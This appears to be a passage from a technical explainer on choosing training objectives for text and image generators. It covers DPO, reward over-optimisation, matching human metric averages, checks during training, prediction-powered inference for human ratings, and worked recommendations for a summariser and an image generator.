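*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and others introduced in 2023, does without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for $p^*$ gives the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so DPO can put these log-ratios into the usual loss for pairwise choices and train the generator directly. The loss falls as the model makes the chosen answer more probable, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the original model. This is simpler than reinforcement learning because the model doesn't have to generate and score new answers during training.

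But the loss only constrains how the two answers compare with each other. Suppose both answers start with a probability of 1%, and training reduces the chosen one to 0.5% and the rejected one to 0.1%. The loss falls, even though 1.4 percentage points of probability have moved to answers that nobody compared. The image method FlowDPO has a similar weakness.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found over-optimisation with DPO and two related methods at all three model sizes tested, from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. Removing the reward model therefore does not prevent over-optimisation, and DPO needs the same checks as the other methods.

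### Matching the human average instead of maximising

Many metrics measure something people want in moderation. Human writers repeat some words, so a program that minimises repetition will eventually produce unnatural text. Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Decoding as Direct Metrics Optimization*, therefore look for the distribution closest to the original model whose average on each metric equals the average for human-written text:

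$$\min_p\ \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[f_k(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{human}}[f_k(y)] \ \text{ for every metric } f_k$$

The solution reweights the original model's outputs:

$$p^*(y) \propto q(y)\, \exp\Big(-\sum_k \mu_k f_k(y)\Big)$$

Suppose 30% of a model's passages contain a repeated phrase, compared with 10% of human passages. Setting $\mu = 1.35$ multiplies the weight of each repetitive passage by 0.26. This lowers their share to 10%, whereas minimising repetition would lower it to zero.

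With one metric, this is the KL-penalty formula with $-\mu$ in place of $1/\beta$. Here human text determines the strength of the correction, whereas a developer who maximises the metric has to guess it.

Exact matching also can't make the model worse at predicting human text. Apart from a constant, $\log(p^*/q)$ depends only on a text's metric scores, whose averages are the same under $p^*$ as in human writing. The average gain in log-likelihood on human text therefore equals $\mathrm{KL}(p^* \| q)$, which is never negative. In the example, the gain is 0.12 nats per passage. Ji and colleagues measured a fall in perplexity from 23.1 to 22.0 for GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text.

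Their method does not change the model's parameters. They fitted $\mu$ for nine metrics of repetition, coherence, diversity and information content. For each opening, the model wrote 25 continuations, and the program picked one at random with probabilities given by the weights. Because the 25 were generated in parallel, this took only 1.35 times as long as greedy decoding, though it used more computation.

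Three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers compared the results with those of four other methods on 100 Wikipedia openings. The table gives the share of comparisons that the matching method won and lost, and the rest were ties:

| Compared with | Fluency | Coherence | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 54% / 33% | 66% / 15% | 45% / 30% |
| Typical decoding | 53% / 30% | 62% / 19% | 44% / 23% |
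| Contrastive decoding | 54% / 35% | 48% / 36% | 48% / 27% |
| Contrastive search | 53% / 34% | 47% / 29% | 41% / 33% |

All the differences were statistically significant except those in fluency against contrastive decoding and in informativeness against contrastive search. On the automatic coherence metric, contrastive decoding scored 68.7, higher than human text at 62.3 and the matching method at 62.5, but the workers judged the matching method's text more coherent than contrastive decoding's.

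The experiment didn't compare matching the nine metrics with maximising them, so it can't show how much matching itself contributed. The researchers also rejected and redid annotations they considered obvious mistakes, such as rating a more repetitive text as more fluent. That may have favoured a method designed to control repetition. In a further test on news summaries, the method had higher ROUGE scores than four other sampling and search methods, but people didn't judge the summaries.

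Matching suits qualities that have a right amount, such as length, repetition or colour saturation. It suits accuracy poorly, because a model should be more accurate than the average writer if it can. It also constrains only the chosen measurements. Generators have exploited the same weakness in FID, which matches only means and covariances. Ji and colleagues' method keeps the model as close as possible to the original, which should reduce that risk.

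### Checking a training run

A held-out metric is most useful when it shares neither data nor a base model with the reward. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their trained models with two judges: a large reward model fitted to the same preference data, and PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those data. Evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more over-optimisation, with win rates falling as the models drifted further, so a developer who had used only the reward model as a judge would have been too optimistic.

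Simple statistics can give an even earlier warning. During training, the developer can plot length, list use, copying from the source or colour saturation alongside the same statistics for outputs that people preferred. The rise in list answers from 8% to 50% would stand out, even though every reward model scored it favourably. Such a change helps the developer decide what to ask people about, though it doesn't prove harm.

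It also helps to read the highest-scoring outputs before training starts. Training on a reward makes outputs like these more common, so they show what the trained model may end up producing. The developer can generate a few thousand outputs and compare the 50 highest-scoring ones to 50 random ones. If the top ones are padded, garbled or oddly similar, the reward needs fixing. Repeating this during training can catch exploits that the original model almost never produced.

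None of these checks replaces human comparisons. People should compare outputs from several checkpoints with those from the original model, in random order and without knowing which model produced which. Testing only the final checkpoint can't show whether an earlier one was better.

Smaller improvements take more votes to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 200 votes if the new model truly wins 60% of the time, 800 if it wins 55%, and 2,200 if it wins 53%. These figures assume no ties and a different prompt for each vote. About 200 votes would usually detect a gain like FLUX.2-dev's, but not one like Ideogram 4's. If the developer uses votes to pick the best of several checkpoints, that checkpoint's margin is partly luck, so the final estimate should come from new votes.

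### Stretching a small human sample

A metric can make human ratings go further without replacing them. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply a statistical method called *prediction-powered inference* to comparisons between two systems. People rate both systems' outputs on a small random sample of inputs, and the metric scores those outputs and many more. The estimated difference in human ratings is

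$$\hat{\delta} = \bar{d}_{\text{rated}} + w\,\big(\bar{f}_{\text{unrated}} - \bar{f}_{\text{rated}}\big)$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average difference in human ratings, $\bar{f}$ is the average difference in metric scores, and $w$ is a weight calculated from the data.

Suppose people rate an old and a new summariser from 1 to 7 on 200 posts, and the new one scores 0.30 higher on average. Its metric score is 0.50 higher on the same posts but only 0.40 higher on 2,000 others, so the rated posts seem to have suited the new summariser unusually well. With $w = 0.5$, the estimate falls to $0.30 + 0.5 \times (0.40 - 0.50) = 0.25$.

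If the metric overrated the new summariser by a full point on every post, both metric averages would rise by 1 and the estimate wouldn't change. This matters after training on the metric, when such inflation is likely. The metric may also track quality less closely by then, which makes it less useful but doesn't bias the estimate.

The proportion of ratings saved is roughly the squared correlation between the human and metric differences. If that correlation is 0.4 and the human differences have a standard deviation of 1.5, the margin of error shrinks from 0.21 to 0.19, which makes the 200 ratings about as precise as 234 ratings without the metric. Savings were similar on five translation datasets from 2022 and 2023, where the best metric for each saved between 9% and 19% of ratings. On the 2022 English-to-German data, the best metric saved 15.5% and BLEU saved 1.3%.

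Estimates from the metric alone look more precise but can be badly wrong. When Gao and colleagues used only scores from GEMBA, a language model prompted to grade translations, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. They also found that people should rate both systems on the same inputs, because different inputs increased the variance of human-only comparisons by 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset.

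The standard test can be unreliable with very small samples. In simulations with 20 ratings, it detected a difference that didn't exist up to 12% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the differences to see what chance alone would produce, stayed close to 5%.

### Choosing an objective for a summariser

For a developer with Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit posts, one reference summary per post and a budget for several thousand human comparisons, likelihood is the right objective to start with, because the model can learn from the references what a summary is. ROUGE is a poor objective to use next, because it did badly on these posts even for selecting summaries. A reward model fitted to labellers' choices is better.

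The developer could train three to five reward models, from different base models if possible, and use the cautious ensemble score to choose the best of 16 summaries. If about 200 blind comparisons show a clear preference for the selected summaries, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can train the model to achieve much of the gain in a single draft, so that users don't have to wait for 16. The developer should keep the 48-token limit and watch how much text the summaries copy from the post. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, the length of the longest sequence of characters shared with the post, gaps allowed, doubled during training.

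A prompted language model is a reasonable choice for a held-out metric. *MetaMetrics* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2024) reports that G-Eval, which uses GPT-4 as the grader, had an average Kendall correlation of 0.42 with human ratings on a set of news summaries. BLEU scored 0.13, as did BERTScore, which compares texts using a neural network. The grader is independent only if no similar model supplies the reward.

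The best choice here is to train on likelihood, then optimise the ensemble moderately, and have people choose the checkpoint. Some of them should also compare the outputs with the post and mark factual errors.

### Choosing an objective for an image generator

Suppose a developer wants to improve a general image generator that already works. The model learned what images look like from the denoising loss, but more of that training won't teach it which pictures users prefer. Training only on a preference model is risky, because doing so has produced saturated colours and missing objects. Averaging PickScore and HPS may not help much, because both start from CLIP and learn from similar votes, so they may well make the same mistakes.

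The objective with the best evidence from human judges is Ban and colleagues', which combines a preference model with a checklist for each prompt. The developer could adopt it with a KL penalty and save frequent checkpoints. A distance based on DINOv2 features would be a suitable held-out check on realism, as long as no reward uses that network. The developer could also plot statistics such as saturation, the share of pictures with people in them, and the share that look like photographs when the prompt doesn't ask for one.

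Voters should say separately which picture they prefer and which fits the prompt better, because training can improve a picture's appeal or its fit to the prompt while worsening the other. Some comparisons should show grids of several pictures per prompt, to reveal any loss of variety.

For this generator, the combined reward is the best choice, and the developer should stop training when votes on either question begin to fall. A Fréchet distance over several feature networks would suit a different goal, such as turning a slow generator into a one-step version or imitating a particular set of images, because closeness to a reference set is then much nearer to what the developer wants.
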